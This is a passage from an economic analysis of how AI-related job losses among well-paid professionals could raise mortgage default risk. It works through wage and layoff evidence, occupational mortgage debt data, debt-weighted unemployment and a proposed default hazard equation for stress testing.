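The evidence on pay so far is mixed. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest for low earners and not significant for top earners, so it has probably not affected most people with large mortgages.

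Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and less exposed occupations. But their figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs. A cut in share awards could reduce a software engineer's income by a quarter with no change in base salary. If the lender counted those awards when it approved the mortgage, the loan would become riskier, but the change would not appear in the unemployment rate or the payroll data.

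Slower hiring hardly affects people who already have a job and a mortgage until they lose the job, when it makes finding another one harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the young workers' gap came from fewer hires, and that people had become less likely to leave exposed jobs. However, they cite one recent study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California, which would be more worrying for mortgage lenders if it held up.

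An occupation can shrink without layoffs if employers stop replacing workers who quit. Korinek and colleagues estimate that 0.63% of workers in office and professional jobs quit in a normal month, or about 7% a year. People quit less when jobs are scarce, however, and on the paper's assumptions the rate could fall to around 3% a year. Employers who cut staff faster than workers quit would have to lay people off, so the speed of the shock matters to banks as well as its size.

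### How much income people get back

Long-serving workers who are laid off tend to suffer large, lasting pay losses. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) followed workers in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left during a mass layoff. About six years later, they still earned roughly 25% less than they would have otherwise.

Davis and von Wachter (2011) added up 20 years of earnings losses for men with at least three years in the job. A man who lost his job in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old earnings if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone who had earned $100,000 a year, that is $140,000 or $280,000.

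It isn't obvious which figure fits an AI shock. National unemployment might stay low, which points to the smaller loss, but demand for a displaced worker's skills could slump deeply. Research by Braxton and Taska suggests such a slump would matter. They used job advertisements to measure how quickly employers' demand for computer skills had risen in each occupation, and attributed about 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Many people no longer qualified for their old kind of work and moved to lower-paid jobs. The model by Korinek and colleagues leaves out this loss, because displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage in the new one.

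For the last term of the formula, 0.75 is a defensible long-run value for experienced workers. The first-year value is lower, since someone who spends six months out of work and then takes a job at 75% of the old salary recovers only 37.5% of a year's old pay. Nobody has measured the recovery rate for people who lost their jobs to AI, because there have been too few of them.

Well-paid professionals may do better or worse than average after losing their jobs. Manning and Aguirre review studies that disagree. In one, American graduates' wages fell 20% after a layoff, compared with 3% for high school dropouts, while a Swedish study found that educated workers lost less. Manning and Aguirre also build an index of how well the workers in each of 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs, based on their savings, how well their skills transfer to other work, how many jobs there are nearby,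 and the share of workers aged 55 or over.

Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million, or 71%, work in occupations that score above the median on this index. Another 6.1 million work in occupations in its bottom quarter, mostly clerical and administrative ones. San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco have below-average shares of workers who are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. In Citrini's memo, mortgage trouble starts in two of those cities.

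This is probably the best argument that a shock to well-paid office work would do less harm than its size suggests. Savings matter especially because they can cover mortgage payments during a job search. But the index describes the typical worker in an occupation, while a bank's losses come from atypical workers, such as a programmer who has just spent all their savings on a down payment. Manning and Aguirre also place accountants and programmers only in the middle of the highly exposed group, because their skills are specialised or many of them are older.

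The index also relies on evidence from ordinary layoffs, when other employers were still hiring. A web developer's skills transfer well to software testing and data analysis, but AI could hit those jobs at the same time. A dense local job market helps a laid-off worker much less when thousands of neighbours with the same skills are also looking. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that the relationships they rely on might not hold for a change on that scale.

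### One occupation worked through

Financial and investment analysts make a reasonable test case. There are about 341,000 of them in the United States, their exposure rating is 50%, and they score near the top of the adaptive-capacity index. In the table, exposure stays at 0.50, and adoption and the net cut come from Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios. Workers are assumed to recover 37.5% of their old pay in the first year and 75% later.

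| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adoption by 2030 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share of affected work cut | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Jobs cut | 2.5% | 11% | 27% |
| Number of jobs cut | 8,500 | 38,000 | 92,000 |
| Occupation's income lost, first year | 1.6% | 7% | 17% |
| Occupation's income lost, later years | 0.6% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

These figures are products of assumptions, and the last two rows treat all the cuts as if they happened at once. In Korinek and colleagues' simulations, the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. If the cuts fell evenly over 2028 and 2029, about 6% of analyst jobs would disappear each year in the substantial scenario and 15% in the extreme one. Employers could achieve much of the 6% cut by not replacing people who quit, but they could not come close to 15% without large layoffs.

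The table also keeps the recovery rate fixed across scenarios, which understates losses in the extreme one. With 92,000 analysts and people from every other exposed occupation looking for work, most would take longer to find a job and would accept lower pay. Korinek and colleagues likewise assume that displaced office workers find it harder to switch occupations in the more severe scenarios.

For a bank, an occupation's total income loss can be misleading on its own. In the substantial scenario, analysts as a group lose 7% of their income in the first year because 11% of them lose more than 60% of their income and the rest lose nothing. Some of that 11% will stop paying their mortgages. A 7% pay cut for all analysts would cause few defaults, because most could still pay. A stress test therefore needs to carry forward both the number of people affected and how much each of them loses, and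 it should run a general pay cut as a separate case.

### Is this guesswork?

The estimated losses depend largely on the assumptions. Small changes in four uncertain fractions compound, so the table's results range from a loss too small to notice to the collapse of the profession. A critic could say that a supervisor determines the result by choosing the inputs.

A stress test needs a plausible severe case, not a forecast, but plausibility is harder to establish for AI job losses than for house prices. The 2008 crisis showed that house prices can fall by about as much as the Fed's scenario assumes, whereas no one can point to a year in which AI eliminated a quarter of the jobs in a profession. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that about 10% of the Americans surveyed hold views in line with the extreme scenario, but public opinion doesn't make up for the missing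 precedent.

A better approach is to base the severe case on evidence where it exists. A supervisor could use the extreme scenario's adoption rate of 0.6 but hold the share of work cut at 0.39, the highest value consistent with Meng and Chen's main estimate. For financial analysts, this gives a loss of about 12% of jobs (0.50 × 0.60 × 0.39). That is a harsh outcome for one profession, and it assumes only that AI spreads quickly and employers respond as strongly as is consistent with current data.

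The national figures would give little warning of a shock like that. In the substantial scenario in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), unemployment is 4.6% in 2030, about where the Fed's recession scenario starts, even though the formula implies that one analyst in nine loses a job. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12%, above the 10% peak in the Fed's scenario, while the economy grows rapidly.

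## Which occupations owe the mortgage debt

If one in nine financial analysts loses their job, the effect on banks depends on how much those analysts owe on their homes. Economists know roughly how much American managers and professionals owe as a group, but much less about any single occupation. Surveys that record people's jobs have small samples, and the loan records that cover millions of people mostly omit their jobs.

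### What managers and professionals owe

The main American source is the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the Federal Reserve asks a few thousand families about their debts, incomes and jobs every three years. Davis and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Indebtedness, the cost of borrowing, and the U.S. working class*, used the surveys from 1989 to 2022 to split households with someone in work into two classes. The first consists of households in which at least one partner is a manager, a professional or self-employed, and the second consists of all the others. The table gives averages over all the surveys.

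| | Managers, professionals and self-employed | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working households | About 54% | About 46% |
| Share of household debt | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| Average debt per household | $174,551 | $68,890 |
| Home mortgage debt relative to income | 86% | 65% |
| Share of income spent on mortgages and student loans | 17.4% | 19.1% |
| Share of income spent on car and other consumer loans | 9.0% | 11.6% |

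The household shares in the first row follow from the average debts and the debt shares. Mortgages on the family home make up a little under three-quarters of the debt in each class, so mortgage debt should also split about 75 to 25. The mortgage-to-income figures are averages that include renters and outright owners, so a typical borrower's loan-to-income ratio is much higher.

The last two rows count only households that have such debts, and the ranking flips. Managers and professionals owe more relative to their income but spend less of it on payments, partly because they borrow at lower interest rates. Their lower DSR makes them look like the safer borrowers before a shock, but they still have the larger debt after a layoff.

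These classes are too broad for an AI scenario. The first puts programmers together with judges and teachers, and the second includes secretaries and customer service staff, who are among the workers most exposed to AI. Splitting the data further doesn't work well because the public version of the survey merges jobs into a handful of groups, and the sample would be too small anyway. About one American worker in 500 is a financial analyst, so the roughly 4,600 families in the 2022 survey would include about a dozen.

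Indirect evidence suggests that AI exposure and mortgage debt overlap. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) builds an index that shifts exposure towards legal, financial and analytical work. In the version calibrated to how people use Claude, 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 4.7% on the benchmark index. Some of that difference arises because Claude's users skew towards well-paid office work. Still, most of the people the index moves out of the exposed group have small mortgages or none.

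Hurlin and Pérignon (2026) find in *The Safe-Tail Paradox* that the borrowers whom credit-scoring models rate as safest are also the most exposed to AI, because exposure rises with income and stable employment. Their stress test uses a synthetic portfolio calibrated to the French mortgage market, so it illustrates the pattern but does not measure any bank's actual loans.

More recent American figures offer only indirect evidence. FRED's *Expenditures* series, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from a government spending survey, shows that households headed by a manager or professional paid an average of $5,957 in mortgage interest in 2024, 31% more than in 2021. But interest is a poor measure of debt, because $300,000 borrowed at 3% costs less than half as much in interest as the same sum borrowed at 6.5%. Higher mortgage rates could account for much of the rise.

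In the newest Survey of Consumer Finances, released in October, median family income rose 7% after inflation while mean income fell 6%, because incomes declined at the upper end (Federal Reserve, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*, 2026). *More US families face heavy debt payments despite rising wealth* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 8.6% of families now spend over 40% of their income on debt payments, up from 6.5% in 2022. These families may not be the ones whose incomes fell, and incomes at the top probably dropped partly because investment gains were unusually large in 2021. But if well-paid families' debts did not shrink along with their incomes, some of them are less able to absorb a pay cut than the older averages suggest.

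### Britain and the Nordic countries

According to one British figure, the lowest-income fifth of households holds only 3% of mortgage debt. Job losses confined to that fifth would barely affect mortgage lenders, however much they raised unemployment. The Office for National Statistics collects both mortgage balances and occupations in its Wealth and Assets Survey, but like the American survey, it covers only a sample of households, which limits what it can show about small occupations.

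Norway could produce better estimates. Its tax authority records every household's income and total debt, and employers report an occupation code for each worker, so a researcher with access to both could add up the debt of each occupation. Denmark has similar registers. Sweden stopped compiling its wealth register after abolishing its wealth tax in 2007.

Norges Bank, the Norwegian central bank, finds that debt has fallen relative to income across households, with the largest declines among those with the highest ratios. It also notes that more new borrowers are taking loans close to 90% of the home's value, after the government raised the limit from 85%. These results group households by how much they owe, so they don't show the debt of specific occupations such as programmers or nurses. The Nordic registers are the best source for a supervisor who wants a solid estimate of mortgage debt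 by detailed occupation, though Norwegian results might not apply to California.

### What the loan records contain

Like the Federal Reserve's loan data, several other loan datasets leave out the employer and job title on a borrower's application. Lenders' disclosures under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act include the borrower's income but not the job. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, publish monthly payment records that also omit the job. British lenders report new mortgages to regulators as Product Sales Data, which separates employees from the self-employed but gives no further detail about their work. The euro area's central loan register, AnaCredit, excludes household loans.

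Two other American surveys could fill part of the gap. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, run by the University of Michigan, follows the same families for decades and records their jobs, mortgage balances and, since 2009, missed payments. The American Community Survey goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year and records detailed occupations and monthly mortgage payments.

| Source | Occupation | Mortgage debt | Main weakness |
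|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's application file | Employer and job title | Yes | Dates from the application |
| Home Mortgage Disclosure Act data | No | Amount lent | Nothing after the loan begins |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac data | No | Balance each month | Covers only the loans they buy |
| Product Sales Data (UK) | Employment status only | Amount lent | Cannot separate occupations |
| Survey of Consumer Finances | A few broad groups | Balance | Small sample |
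| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | Detailed | Balance | About 9,000 families |
| American Community Survey | Detailed | Monthly payment only | No balance |
| Norwegian registers | Detailed | Total debt | Restricted access |

The American Community Survey seems the most useful of these for a first attempt. A supervisor could use it to calculate the share of income that web developers or accountants spend on their mortgages, and to estimate their loan balances from the payments. The balance estimates would be rough, because the same payment supports a much larger loan at 3% than at 6.5%.

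The lender's file is the only source that ties a job to a particular loan, and it goes out of date. If all office and professional workers were equally likely to quit, nearly a third would leave their jobs at least once within five years at the quit rate Korinek and colleagues estimate. Most who leave probably stay in the same line of work, so the employer's name becomes outdated faster than the occupation. Lenders also record job titles as free text, and "associate" or "consultant" could describe many different occupations.

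Americans who borrowed at around 3% in 2020 and 2021 have had little reason to refinance and fill in a new application, so lenders' information on their jobs is now about five years old. British borrowers renew their deals every few years, but those who take a new rate from the same lender often do so without a fresh income check.

### Using location instead

Without data on borrowers' occupations, analysts use where borrowers live instead. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has published AI exposure scores for American counties and metropolitan areas. Its researchers multiply each occupation's exposure by its share of local jobs and add up the results. Brookings rates computer and mathematical work at 75% and construction at 5.6%. If each accounts for a tenth of a county's jobs, and the other jobs average 35%, the county scores 36%.

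Anderson and Kogler, of the mortgage analytics firm RiskSpan, argue that data on borrowers' occupations is too incomplete to use, and instead use the Brookings exposure scores to stress test securitised loans. Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, scores 42.8%. The counties around Seattle, Manhattan, Washington and Boston also score near the top, and Riverside, inland from Los Angeles, scores just under 30%. Across states, exposure closely tracks the share of adults with a bachelor's degree.

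The method works well for house prices. If programmers in Seattle have to sell their homes, a Seattle nurse's home also loses value, so the loss given default (LGD) on the nurse's mortgage rises whatever happens to nursing jobs.

Location is a poor predictor of which borrowers will default. Suppose people in exposed occupations make up 20% of borrowers in one county and 12% in another, and 10% of them lose their jobs while no other borrowers do. A model based on location would assign every borrower a 2% chance of job loss in the first county and 1.2% in the second. The true chances in both counties are 10% for exposed borrowers and zero for the rest, a difference the model does not capture.

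The scores also count jobs rather than mortgage debt. A county with many exposed workers could have few mortgages at risk if most of those workers rent, as many do in Manhattan. A programmer who lives in Idaho and works remotely for a San Francisco firm may owe more than any of their neighbors.

### Debt-weighted unemployment

A supervisor who did have debt shares by occupation could combine them with job losses in a single number. Debt-weighted unemployment counts each worker in proportion to the mortgage debt owed. For each occupation, let w be its share of workers, d its share of mortgage debt and Δu the rise in its unemployment rate in percentage points. Summing over all occupations:

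National rise = Σ (w × Δu)

Debt-weighted rise = Σ (d × Δu)

Subtracting the first from the second gives

Debt-weighted rise = national rise + Σ ((d − w) × Δu)

The last term measures how far debt and job losses coincide. An occupation adds to it if its share of the debt exceeds its share of the workers, and subtracts from it if its share of the debt is smaller. If unemployment rises by the same amount in every occupation, the term is zero, because the debt shares and the worker shares each sum to one. It is positive when unemployment rises most in occupations whose workers owe more than average, and negative when the job losses fall mainly on people who owe little. The term is the covariance between an occupation's relative debt per worker and its rise in unemployment.

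Suppose that exposed occupations make up 30% of mortgage borrowers and owe 45% of the debt, and that unemployment rises by 3 points both nationally and among borrowers. If the rise is the same in every occupation, unemployment weighted by mortgage debt also rises by 3 points. If unemployment rises only in the exposed occupations, it has to rise by 10 points there to produce the same overall increase (0.30 × 10 = 3). Debt-weighted unemployment then rises by 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 points. The extra 1.5 points is (0.45 − 0.30) × 10.

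The gap can be much wider when the count of workers includes renters. Unemployment rises by 3 percentage points in both of the hypothetical economies described at the start, but the debt-weighted rise is zero where renters lose their jobs and 16 points where indebted professionals do.

The Davis and Konstantinidis figures give a rough sense of scale for the United States, if household shares can stand in for worker shares. Weighted by mortgage debt, a 3-point rise in national unemployment would be 4.2 points if it fell entirely on managers, professionals and the self-employed, and 1.6 points if it fell entirely on other workers. The same rise in unemployment could therefore involve more than twice as much mortgage debt, depending on who loses their jobs. A shock to a narrower group of heavy borrowers could exceed 4.2 points.

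If workers in the exposed occupations make up 30% of the labor force and owe 45% of mortgage debt, their unemployment rate would have to rise by about 12 points to affect as much of that debt as the 5.5-point rise in national unemployment in the Federal Reserve's test. The national rate would then rise by only 3.7 points.

Unemployment by occupation is easier to measure than each occupation's share of mortgage debt. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), for example, charts quarterly unemployment risk for each major occupation group, state by state. The measure leaves out pay cuts, though a supervisor could replace the rise in unemployment with the share of income each occupation loses. It also counts every dollar of debt the same, whether the borrower has two years of savings or none.

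### Do people with risky incomes borrow less?

The extra term would be small, or even negative, if people in risky jobs avoided large mortgages. They have good reason to do so when their pay and local house prices move together. An oil slump that puts a Houston oil engineer out of work may also lower the value of the engineer's house, just when selling it would help.

In *Labor Income, Housing Prices, and Homeownership*, Davidoff (2006) found that people whose incomes moved more closely with local house prices owned less housing. A one-standard-deviation increase in this co-movement was associated with a home worth about $7,500 less. The effect is in the direction theory predicts, but it is small relative to the price of a house and leaves in place most of the risk that income and home value fall together.

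It also concerns the value of the home rather than the size of the mortgage. A buyer worried about a layoff might choose a cheaper house but still borrow nearly all of the price to keep savings in the bank. People comfortable with risk may also be more likely to take volatile jobs and to borrow heavily.

Such caution also depends on knowing about the risk. Oil engineers, their lenders and their neighbours have seen oil slumps before. Programmers and accountants have mostly seen rising pay and low unemployment, so they had little reason to hold back when they bought. Lenders relied on the same history, and these borrowers' high incomes and good credit scores qualified them for large loans. A new risk is therefore likely to fall on people who borrowed as if their income were safe, which would explain the pattern Hurlin and Pérignon find.

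The risk of AI job losses is now publicly known, and new buyers can respond to it. One person quoted in WTOP's *If AI replaces white-collar workers, what happens when they can’t pay* (2026) thought lenders might ask applicants in exposed occupations for larger down payments. Another doubted that higher unemployment would change how lenders calculate debt-to-income ratios, which depend on the applicant's current income. A change in lending rules would affect only new loans, and people who bought in 2021 cannot reduce their mortgages without selling or finding cash to pay them down.

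Longer loans make the problem worse. *Demographics, deposits and data* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, sorted British mortgages into groups of similar borrowers and found that the median term had lengthened by two years in every group since 2015. In two of the groups, it is now up to five years longer than in the mid-2000s. A longer term lowers the monthly payment but requires the borrower to have a steady income for more years, and nobody can predict how secure an accountant's pay will be in the 2050s.

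### Couples in the same line of work

Most sizeable mortgages depend on more than one income. FRED's *Consumer Unit Characteristics* series shows an average of 1.8 earners in households headed by a manager or professional in 2024. The average for all American households, including retired ones, was 1.3, according to Meyers, Paulin and Thiel at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A second salary is good protection against an occupational shock if it comes from a different occupation.

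Suppose each partner in a couple has a 10% chance of losing their job. If the two risks are independent, both lose their jobs in 1% of couples, and exactly one does in 18%. If both work in the same occupation, one layoff makes the other more likely. If it raises the other partner's chance to 30%, both lose their jobs in 3% of couples, and exactly one does in 14%. Fewer couples lose any income, but three times as many lose all their pay, and those couples are the most likely to default. Debt-weighted unemployment is the same in both cases, because the same number of people with the same debts are out of work.

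Partners who work for the same company face a similar problem even if one is a programmer and the other works in personnel. If the company closes their office, it lays off both at once, and their savings may fall too if they own its shares.

The usual statistics don't show how many couples with mortgages share an occupation. The spending survey behind the FRED series classifies a household by the job of the first person the respondent names as owning or renting the home. Davis and Konstantinidis look at both partners but put a household in the professional class if either one qualifies, so a manager married to an electrician counts the same as two managers. The American Community Survey lists every adult's occupation and could provide that number. Only the lender's application file has both partners' employers next to the size of their loan.

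## How lost income leads to mortgage default

Most people who lose their jobs keep paying their mortgages, so a bank that wrote off all the debt counted in debt-weighted unemployment would overstate its losses many times over. A stress test also needs to estimate the share of those borrowers who stop paying, and economists have long disagreed about why they stop.

### Three accounts of default

In a strategic default, a borrower stops paying only because the home is worth less than the loan, which is called negative equity or being underwater. For example, a hospital manager with a secure job owes $400,000 on a home that would now sell for $280,000. The manager can afford the payments but defaults because renting a similar home would cost less. If most defaults happened like this, an AI shock would hurt mortgage lenders only by lowering house prices. In a city where many programmers had to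 sell their homes, teachers would default as readily as programmers, so knowing a borrower's occupation would not help a bank predict default.

In a cash-flow default, the household can no longer make the payment, whatever the home is worth. For example, a translator who owes $200,000 on a $300,000 home might lose most of their clients and run out of savings. Selling the home would clear the debt, but a sale can take months, and lenders rarely let someone with no income borrow against a house in the meantime. If households default for this reason, AI job losses cause defaults even where house prices hold up, although the bank usually gets its money back when the home sells.

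Double-trigger default requires both a loss of income and a home worth less than the loan. Suppose an accountant owes $380,000 on a home worth $350,000. While employed, the accountant keeps paying because moving is expensive and prices may recover. After losing the job, the accountant can no longer afford the payments, and selling the home would not raise enough to repay the loan. If the home were worth $450,000, the accountant could sell it and repay the bank. On this account, an AI shock does the most damage where job losses are concentrated enough to reduce local house prices as well as incomes.

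Campbell and Cocco (2015), in *A Model of Mortgage Default*, put income and house prices into one formal model. A household with a mortgage faces uncertain income, house prices, inflation and interest rates. Each year it chooses how much to spend and whether to pay, refinance or default. The 2014 working-paper version splits the result into two parts:

Chance of default = chance of negative equity × chance of default given negative equity

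A high loan-to-value ratio (LTV) raises the chance of negative equity. A high loan-to-income ratio does not affect that chance, but it makes a household with negative equity default sooner because the payments take more of its income. In most of the cases Campbell and Cocco simulate, fewer than 10% of households default at LTVs up to 130%. Households with riskier incomes default at lower LTVs than others. The equation's main weakness is that it does not allow for default by households that still have equity.

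### What the tests found

The best test so far is *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023), which linked 3.2 million mortgages serviced by the American bank Chase to the same customers' checking accounts. It counted a borrower as in default after three missed payments. Between 2008 and 2015, during the worst American housing slump since the 1930s, the linked data included about 87,000 defaults (62%) by borrowers whose homes were worth more than their loans and 53,000 by underwater borrowers, who owed more than their homes were worth.

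Borrowers with equity have no strategic reason to default, so some misfortune must have caused their defaults, and their income losses provide a benchmark. In the year before default, their monthly income fell by an average of 93% of a mortgage payment, or roughly a quarter of their income. Among underwater borrowers, monthly income fell by 87% of a payment for those who defaulted but by only 1% for the group as a whole. If the underwater defaults had been purely strategic, the defaulters' income should have stayed as flat as the group's. The share of underwater defaults that required a misfortune is therefore (87 − 1) ÷ (93 − 1), or about 94%, which means at most 6% were purely strategic.

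To divide the remaining defaults into double-trigger and cash-flow defaults, Ganong and Noel estimated how many underwater defaults negative equity had caused, using regional differences in how much house prices swing. About 30% would not have happened without negative equity. Subtracting the 6% that were strategic leaves 24% that were double-trigger defaults. The other 70% were cash-flow defaults, which would have happened even without negative equity.

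These shares describe underwater defaults only, and "misfortune" covers illness and divorce as well as job loss. The method also assumes that a misfortune cuts income by the same amount whether or not the borrower has equity. The data support this for unemployment, the one event Ganong and Noel could observe reliably.

*Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* (Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2015) estimates that 38% of households in default could have paid their mortgage. Earlier studies had put the share of such strategic defaults at between 30% and 70%. The paper uses data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics for 2009, 2011 and 2013 on the income, spending, employment and payment records of 7,404 households with mortgages. It counts a mortgage as affordable if the household could pay it and still spend as much on everything else as in the year before.

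The same data give reason to doubt that these 38% were strategic. Among defaulters with LTVs below 90%, nearly all of whom had something to lose by defaulting, a third also counted as able to pay, compared with 41% of those with higher LTVs. Most of the apparent strategic default is therefore probably hardship that the survey misses. For example, its income figures cover the previous calendar year, so they can miss a recent pay cut. Ganong and Noel reanalysed the survey with their own method and also found little strategic default.

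The study by Gerardi and colleagues is more useful on job loss itself. A household whose head had been unemployed in the past year was about 5 percentage points more likely to be at least two payments behind, and a household where both partners had been unemployed was more than 8 points more likely. The head's job loss had as large an effect as a 35-point fall in home equity. Only about 3% of the whole sample was that far behind, so 5 points is a big increase, but the great majority of households hit by unemployment were still paying.

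Low home equity added more to default risk for households with little income left after the mortgage payment. Raising the LTV from 75% to 125% increased estimated default risk from about 3% to 5% for borrowers with plenty left, and from 10% to 17% for those with little. Even among households with LTVs above 90% and too little income to cover both the mortgage and subsistence, 80% kept paying. They presumably drew on savings, credit cards or relatives, though the survey is conducted only every two years and doesn't show where the money came from.

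Together, the two studies suggest that job loss is the main danger and that falling house prices make it worse. A shock that put many well-paid borrowers out of work would cause defaults even in cities where prices held up. Strategic default looks like a minor risk at any LTV a bank is likely to see, since Ganong and Noel found little of it below an LTV of 200%. They estimate that borrowers see defaulting as being as bad as a permanent 25% cut in their spending, which would explain why so few choose it.

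### Why the local unemployment rate hides the effect

Despite the importance of job loss, many default models have found unemployment almost irrelevant. Loan records do not show whether the borrower still has a job, so modellers use the local unemployment rate instead, as the Federal Reserve's mortgage model does. Gyourko and Tracy (2014), in *Reconciling theory and empirics on the role of unemployment in mortgage default*, attributed this finding to the use of local rates.

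A 2013 working paper examined American loans of the kind insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which backs mortgages with small down payments. About 0.5% of these loans defaulted in an average month. A one-point rise in a metropolitan area's unemployment rate added only 0.0357 percentage points to the monthly default rate, while a credit score below 580 instead of above 680 added about 1.2 points.

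Suppose that losing a job raises a borrower's chance of default by 6.45 percentage points a month. If unemployment rises by one point in a county with 10,000 borrowers and 100 of them lose their jobs, there will be 6.45 extra defaults a month. Spread over all 10,000 borrowers, that is an increase of 0.0645 points. A model that uses only the county's unemployment rate will therefore estimate an effect 100 times smaller than the effect on a borrower who was laid off.

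The local unemployment rate is also a poor guide to whether borrowers have jobs, because it includes renters and every borrower had a job when the loan began. Gyourko and Tracy simulated job histories for 150,000 people and attached them to real mortgages. When the unemployment rate rose by one point, the average borrower's chance of being unemployed rose by only 0.55 points. Dividing the original estimate of 0.0357 by this increase, written as the fraction 0.00553, gives the 6.45 points used above, which is about 180 times the original estimate.

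Gyourko and Tracy do not take the 6.45 figure literally. They claim only that unemployment matters at least as much as a bad credit score. The true figure is probably much lower for professionals with large down payments, who tend to have more equity to fall back on than FHA borrowers. Gerardi and colleagues independently support the main point. The link between unemployment and default disappeared when they replaced each household's own unemployment with the state's rate.

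The small coefficient causes little error in predicting total defaults in an ordinary recession, because a tiny effect on everyone adds up to as many defaults as a large effect on a few. The error becomes large when a different group of people loses their jobs. In the hypothetical economies from the opening section, 300,000 of the million workers have mortgages, so 30,000 job losses spread evenly across all workers would put 9,000 borrowers out of work. If the layoffs hit only indebted professionals, all 30,000 would be borrowers, and a model fitted to evenly spread losses would predict less than a third of the extra defaults.

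Past recessions did not spread job losses evenly. In Gerardi and colleagues' sample, 5% of mortgage holders were unemployed, while the national rate averaged 8.5%, so the shortfall would probably be even larger.

### Savings and the timing of default

Among borrowers who default, those with more savings tend to default later after their income drops. *Falling Behind* (Farrell, Bhagat and Zhao, 2018) followed Chase customers who defaulted and grouped them by their bank balance about a year earlier. Those with less than $794 cut their mortgage payments in the same month that their income dropped, and were in default three months later. Those with more had about two mortgage payments saved on average. Their income dropped by about the same amount, but they defaulted eight months after the drop.

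Among borrowers who defaulted, those in the top quarter by income, with average earnings above $110,000 when they took out the loan, began missing payments one or two months after their income fell, just as the lowest earners did. A good salary at the time of application therefore does not by itself protect a borrower whose income later falls. This evidence covers only borrowers who defaulted, so it does not mean that high earners default as often as low earners.

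The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Trading Equity for Liquidity* (2019) makes it easier to judge how large a savings cushion borrowers need, because it included borrowers who never missed a payment. Among those with less than one mortgage payment in their Chase accounts in January 2013, 3.2% defaulted the next year. The rate was 0.5% among those with three to four payments saved, and saving more than four made little difference. Borrowers with less than one payment saved made up a third of the total but three-quarters of defaults.

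Savings seemed to matter more than a slightly larger down payment. Borrowers with an LTV of 91% and almost no savings defaulted at a rate of 4.2%, compared with 1.3% for borrowers with an LTV of 93% and three to four mortgage payments saved. Part of the gap must reflect other differences between people who save and people who don't. The JPMorgan Chase Institute also could not see money customers kept at other banks, so an extra payment in savings probably protects borrowers less than these figures suggest.

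### An equation for default

A bank with the right data could combine these findings in a hazard equation, which gives the chance (h) that a loan not yet in default goes into default this month:

ln(h ÷ (1 − h)) = a + b₁J + b₂D + b₃S + b₄V + b₅(J × D) + b₆(J × S) + b₇(J × V)

J is 1 if the main earner has lost a job and not found another, and 0 otherwise. D is the household's DSR, measured in tens of percentage points above 25%. It is based on the household's income when its usual earners are working, so a pay cut changes D and a layoff changes J. S is the number of mortgage payments the household's savings would cover, minus three. V is the LTV, measured in tens of percentage points above 80%. All four are zero for a reference borrower who is in work and has a DSR of 25%, three payments saved and an LTV of 80%.

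| Coefficient | Expected sign | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| a | Negative | The reference borrower's risk |
| b₁ | Positive | Job loss, for an otherwise identical borrower |
| b₂ | Positive | Ten more points of DSR while in work, for instance after a pay cut |
| b₃ | Negative | One more payment in savings while in work |
| b₄ | Positive | Ten more points of LTV while in work, including any strategic default |
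| b₅ | Positive | The extra harm from a high DSR after a job loss |
| b₆ | Negative | The extra protection from savings after a job loss |
| b₇ | Positive | The extra harm from a high LTV after a job loss, as in double-trigger default |

Each coefficient multiplies the odds of default by e raised to the power of that coefficient. None of the studies above estimates the whole equation, but they suggest rough sizes for some of the coefficients. If job loss raises a household's risk of default from 3% to 8%, as the results of Gerardi and colleagues imply, the odds nearly triple and b₁ is about 1. The same results also show risk rising from 3% to 5% over 50 points of LTV, which implies a b₄ of about 0.1, or an increase in the odds of about 11% for every ten points.

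The double-trigger term, b₇, would be surprisingly close to zero. Over the same 50 points of LTV, the risk rose by 7 percentage points for borrowers with little spare income, from 10% to 17%, and by 2 points for comfortable borrowers. But the odds rose by similar factors, about 1.8 for the first group and 1.7 for the second. Because the equation multiplies risks together, a high LTV automatically adds more percentage points to the risk of someone already in trouble. A b₇ of zero would therefore not mean that double-trigger defaults do not exist.

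The savings terms are harder to estimate. The drop from 3.2% to 0.5% over about three payments would put b₃ at around −0.6, but those figures include both people who kept their jobs and people who lost them, and savers differ from non-savers in other ways. Estimating b₆ requires knowing each borrower's savings before the layoff. Banks that hold both the mortgage and the checking account could see those savings, but they would still need to get the borrower's occupation from the loan application.

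### Debt against income and debt against the home

The loan-to-income ratio (LTI) and debt service ratio (DSR) matter most for whether a household misses a payment after an income shock. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) matters most for whether the household can avoid default by selling the home, and for how much the bank loses if the household defaults.

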